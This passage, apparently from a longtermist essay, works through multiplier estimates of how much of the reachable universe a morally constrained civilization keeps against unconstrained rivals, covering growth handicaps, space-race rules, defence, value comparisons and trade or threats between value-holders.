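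This loss can happen without an outside rival. If u is a yearly rate, it adds to h, and their sum must stay below 7×10⁻¹¹ for constrained agents to keep half of their holdings over ten billion years. A perfectly defended civilization in which one member in a million abandoned the constraint each year would be mostly unconstrained after about 700,000 years.

The loss is much faster if those who abandon the constraint also grow faster. If one member in a million abandons it each year and the constraint lowers annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, defectors outnumber the remaining members after about 6,900 years. Making defection ten times rarer delays this by only about 2,300 years, because even a few defectors soon multiply. While the group is still growing, it therefore has to find and restrain its defectors as well as keep them rare. After saturation, secure property lines would prevent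 defectors from taking over their neighbours' holdings.

When errors are random, the arithmetic strongly supports Shulman's reply that machines can correct them by comparing copies. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of changing in a year, and once a year a machine resets each bit in every copy to the majority value. Over ten billion years, a billion-bit set of instructions would suffer about 30 million lasting errors with three copies and about 100 with five. With seven copies, the chance of even one lasting error would be less than one in a thousand.

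Restoring old versions also helps. If each year one in a billion constrained systems drops the constraint, and inspectors restore one in ten million of those that have dropped it, the constrained fraction settles at 99 percent. The inspectors can be slow, as long as they restore systems at a much higher rate than systems drop the constraint, and do not drop it themselves.

Copies offer less protection against changes that the agents make on purpose. A persuasive argument could convince all seven copies at once, and a majority vote would then preserve the new view. Carlsmith also notes that agents who first want power as a means to something else may come to want it for itself. An error-correcting code can't be used to determine whether a civilization that drops an old prohibition has been corrupted or has discovered that the prohibition was a mistake. Making the prohibition impossible to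 change would protect it from corruption but would also prevent the civilization from dropping it if it proved mistaken.

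## Combining the steps in worked estimates

Growth, the race for space and the long period afterwards each multiply the constrained agent's odds by some number. If the stages are independent, the whole estimate fits on one line:

final odds = starting odds × growth multiplier × race multiplier × security multiplier.

The growth multiplier is G^(−ε) for a proportional handicap. The race multiplier is the territory the constrained agent wins per unit of resources it has at launch, divided by the same figure for its rival. The security multiplier is exp(−ht) for an extra loss rate h that lasts t years.

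Suppose the three multipliers are 0.74, 0.97 and 0.9. Starting from equal shares, multiplying them together gives odds of 0.65, which is a share of 39 percent. The conversion to a share has to come last, because losses of share do not add up. For example, two steps that would each take an agent from 50 percent to 5 percent on their own together leave it with about a quarter of one percent, although the separate losses sum to 90 percentage points.

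The growth multiplier is greater than 1 if an agent's patience outweighs its scruples. Altruists might also choose to have more children, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will aim at what is good. If saving raised an agent's growth rate by 2 percent of its value and scruples lowered it by 1 percent, the agent would finish with a 57 percent share after growth by a factor of 10¹³.

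### Four cases

All four cases start from equal shares. Growth before the race multiplies the rival's resources by 10¹³, roughly the ratio of the Sun's total output to today's power use. In cases 1, 2 and 4, a treaty then divides the reachable universe in proportion to each side's resources at launch. In case 3, the two sides start 10 light-years apart with equal resources, and each keeps whatever it reaches first.

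| Case | Growth | Race | Security | Final share | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth handicap of 1%, secure holdings | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 43% | Handicap, and growth before the division |
| 2. Growth handicap of 10%, secure holdings | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 5% | Size of the handicap |
| 3. Speed penalty of 1%, first arrival decides | 1 | Almost 0 | 1 | Almost nothing | Rule for claiming territory |
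| 4. Growth handicap of 0.1%, then an extra loss of 10⁻⁹ a year for 10¹⁰ years | 0.97 | 1 | 0.000045 | 0.004% | Rate of loss |

The share in case 1 is fairly stable. A further tenfold increase in growth before the division lowers it only from 43 to 42 percent, while doubling the handicap lowers it to 35 percent. The figures in cases 1 and 2 also depend on how the treaty divides space. If each side got half regardless of size, both cases would end at 50 percent.

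Secure holdings may still need guarding. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online essay on space governance, guesses that an attacker would need about five times as much energy as the defender to take a star system, possibly twenty times. Its reasons are that a cloud of debris would give early warning, that repairs use less energy than attacks across interstellar space, and that an attacker cannot see what defences will exist when its weapons arrive. At five to one, the owner has to set aside a fifth of its energy for defence. If the rival spends nothing on defence because it knows the constrained agent never attacks, the constrained agent in case 1 ends with 37 percent of what the two have left for other purposes, or 41 percent at twenty to one.

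In case 3, the constrained side keeps less than a trillionth of one percent if ships can fly through its territory. With the same penalty, it would keep 48.5 percent under a treaty that divided the sky equally between the two sides.

Starting positions also matter. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models civilizations that appear at random in many places. The amount of space each type fills depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. In one scenario, civilizations expanding at 1 percent of light speed are 100,000 times as common as those expanding at half of light speed. The product for the slow type is 80 percent of that for the fast type, so the two are nearly balanced. A type that is 1 percent slower does about as well as one that is 3 percent rarer, and would get 49 percent of the space against an equally common rival. Case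 3 therefore applies to neighbouring civilizations, and is far too pessimistic about slow ones scattered across the universe.

A late start has a different effect. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) considers a civilization that starts expanding when it first sees a rival expanding. Moving the rival from just outside the supercluster to 8 billion light-years away changes the latecomer's final volume by less than a factor of two over a wide range of speeds. Distance has little effect because a more distant rival has had a longer head start. If both travel at half the speed of light and the rival is fairly near, the latecomer arrives first in about a quarter of the sky, whether the rival is a thousand or a million light-years away.

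The final share in case 4 depends almost entirely on what happens after growth. Removing the growth handicap would raise the share from 0.0044 percent to 0.0045 percent. Dividing the loss rate by 10 would raise the share to 26 percent, and dividing it by 100 would raise the share to 47 percent.

### When the stages are not independent

Multiplying the odds gives the wrong answer if resources at launch decide who wins the race. Without a treaty, the richer of two groups might reach all the territory first, and the 43 percent in case 1 would fall to zero. We can represent different rules for how resources translate into territory by raising the odds at launch to a power p before continuing. If p is 0, both sides get equal territory whatever their resources. If p is 1, territory is proportional to resources, and a very large p gives the richer side everything. With p at 5.4, as in Forethought's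 example of a leading country that claims most of the solar system, case 1 would end at 17 percent instead of 43.

The energy needed for a launch affects p. *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on settling other galaxies, calculates that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start settling the reachable universe. The constrained side in case 2 has 5 percent of the Sun's output, so it would need about five days. Random differences in travel time would probably outweigh a five-day gap. So if both fleets had the same top speed and neither side gained by sending more probes, p would be close to 0 and even case 2 would end near 50 percent. But the richer side will have energy to spare. If it uses the extra energy to send more probes, p moves towards 1, and if it can use that energy to go faster, p may be far higher.

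The contest might also end before anyone launches. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that control of the long-run future will probably be settled on Earth or around the Sun, and hardly ever in the race between stars. Solar collectors in orbit can power the mining and manufacture of more collectors, so a small lead grows quickly. The essay estimates that someone starting four years late would need 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. The leader could end up with five times its rival's energy and use it to destroy the rival's collectors or stop its ships. With a fivefold gap, the slower side gets 17 percent of the galaxies under a proportional rule, and none if the leader can keep it from launching.

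One reader of the essay objected that no such gap would open, because everyone with the technology would start at once rather than fall behind. This is a good reply if both sides are trying to win, but it is less reassuring for a civilization that would stop to deliberate on moral grounds.

The race and the period of losses can also overlap. Ord calculates that ships travelling at a constant fraction of light speed would take 30 billion years to get to half of the galaxies they can ever reach. If settlement and losses begin together in case 4, the ten billion years of losses would end before settlement was half complete. The case 4 estimate would then overstate the damage, because it applies all ten billion years of losses to every galaxy, including those not yet settled.

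The security multiplier applies to the odds if the galaxies the constrained agent loses are left empty. If the rival takes them, the total does not shrink, so the multiplier applies to the constrained agent's share instead, and Case 4 ends at 0.002 percent rather than 0.004 percent.

Uncertainty about the rules lowers the expected share further. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to a treaty like the one in case 1, accepts Greenblatt's 80 percent chance of strong defence, and expects almost no share otherwise. If the two chances are independent, the expected share is 20 percent.

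### Four common mistakes

A growth handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year, applied for ten billion years, would divide the odds by a number with more than four million digits. This calculation is wrong because it keeps applying the handicap after growth has stopped. An estimate makes this error if the growth rate multiplied by the time exceeds ln G. For G = 10¹³, ln G is about 30, so growth at 2 percent a year can last only about 1,500 years, and only a rate of loss can continue after that.

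The opposite error is to assume that shares are secure after saturation. An estimate that makes this error leaves out h, so it gives the same share ten billion years after saturation as on the first day. For case 4, that share would be 49 percent. Assuming that h is zero may be right, but it needs an argument about defence or treaties, because the end of growth does not justify it.

An estimate can also count growth into space twice. Ord puts the starlight of the reachable universe at 4×10⁴⁶ watts, which is 10²⁰ times the Sun's output. Somebody might include this in G, raising it to 10³³, and then apply a further loss for the race to the same galaxies. The sign of this mistake is a G that includes growth after the sides divide space, used together with a separate race multiplier. In case 2, the larger G alone would lower the share from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, even though the treaty has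 already fixed the borders.

The last mistake is to treat spending that the agent can defer as a permanent handicap. Suppose the Eudaimonians plan to spend a tenth of their income on happy lives. If they spend it throughout the growth period while the Locusts reinvest theirs, the Eudaimonians are in case 2 and end with 5 percent. If they wait until saturation, they keep 50 percent and can then spend far more on happy lives than before. An estimate contains this mistake if its handicap comes from what the agent wants to do with its resources eventually. Refusals to steal or to dismantle inhabited planets belong in the calculation from the start.

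### From share to value

Shulman assumed that value is proportional to resources, so that an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians. This takes the Locusts' half to be worth nothing. More generally, let r be the value of what the rival does with a unit of resources, as the constrained agent judges it, compared with what the agent would do with the same unit. If s is the agent's share, total value as a fraction of the maximum is

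s + r(1 − s).

| Constrained agent's share | r = 0.1 | r = 0 | r = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| 43% (case 1) | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| 5% (case 2) | 14% | 5% | −5% |
| 0.004% (case 4) | 10% | 0.004% | −10% |

Each percentage point of lost share lowers total value by 1 − r points. If the rival wants the same things and differs only in being willing to steal for them, r is close to 1 and the loss of share hardly matters. The constrained agent would still have reason to regret the thefts, but the stolen resources would still go to good ends. If the rival creates misery, as Shulman allowed that Locusts might, the future can be worse than an empty universe even if the constrained agent keeps a modest share.

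Christiano's 2013 essay suggests that r is very low for self-interested people. He suspected that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 percent of resources, which would require their resources to do more than 99 times as much good per unit as everyone else's. He reasoned that self-interested people have little motive to create large new populations or to make sure those populations enjoy their lives. Most resources might go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy.

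This is a reason to worry about small shares. If altruists do 100 times as much good per unit of resources as others, a future in which they hold 1 percent of resources has only about 4 percent of the value of one in which they hold half, even though they produce just over half of the value in the 1 percent future.

Christiano was more hopeful about bargaining. He expected a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences to be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. With r at 0.1, altruists with a 1 percent share would produce only about 9 percent of the value, and losing some of that share would matter slightly less. The two estimates are compatible because Christiano's concerns what people want for the distant future, while the other concerns self-interest.

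Value may also grow more slowly or more quickly than resources. Someone who wants only one flourishing galaxy loses nothing in case 4, where the constrained side keeps about 450,000 galaxies. In case 3, the constrained side keeps about two million stars, a tiny fraction of the Milky Way.

In the discussion of *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai gave an example of the opposite kind. A black hole's capacity to absorb waste heat grows with the square of its mass, so a civilization that computes with the help of black holes might get four times the value from twice the matter. Two equal owners who kept their matter separate would then each get a quarter of what one owner of everything could get. They could avoid the loss by pooling their matter and sharing the result, if they trusted each other. The effect has a limit, because the expansion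 of the universe keeps most matter apart. Ord estimates that a civilization could gather at most about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies in one place. The largest natural clusters have only a few thousand. Value would again be roughly proportional to resources across many separate clusters.

### Trade between holders of different values

Trade can raise the value of a share without changing its size. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants. Groups can also gain from trade if they value different locations or differ in their patience or attitude to risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve two values at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care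 mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

The gains are much smaller when both sides want as much as possible of different things and are equally patient. Each side then values every galaxy, so a compromise is unlikely to produce much more than each could produce alone. Forethought concludes that the share people with such a view hold before trading becomes crucial. It guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with such open-ended wants as in the whole population. So if altruists had 1 percent of all wealth and everyone with limited wants sold their distant galaxies, altruists might end up with about a tenth of those galaxies.

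The timing of the bargain could matter a great deal. People who are not yet rich may trade away distant galaxies for things they can enjoy soon. Once they have all of those things, they may begin to want galaxies for themselves, even if only as collectors' items, and would then ask for more in exchange.

A constrained agent can also compensate a rival for showing restraint. Suppose that in case 2 the rival would lose 0.1 percent of its resources by leaving inhabited planets alone. The constrained agent could make up that loss with 2 percent of its own resources, which would protect inhabited planets across a territory twenty times the size of its own. But a rival that expects compensation has a reason to threaten planets it would otherwise have ignored.

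Forethought regards threats as the main danger to this kind of bargaining. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried a threat out. Threats that rivals carry out could be worse still, because producing harm may take far fewer resources than producing an equal amount of good. Suppose the rival in case 1 uses 1 percent of its resources to carry out threats, and each unit does 40 times as much harm as a unit of the constrained agent's resources does good. The harm would cancel more than half the value of the agent's 43 percent.
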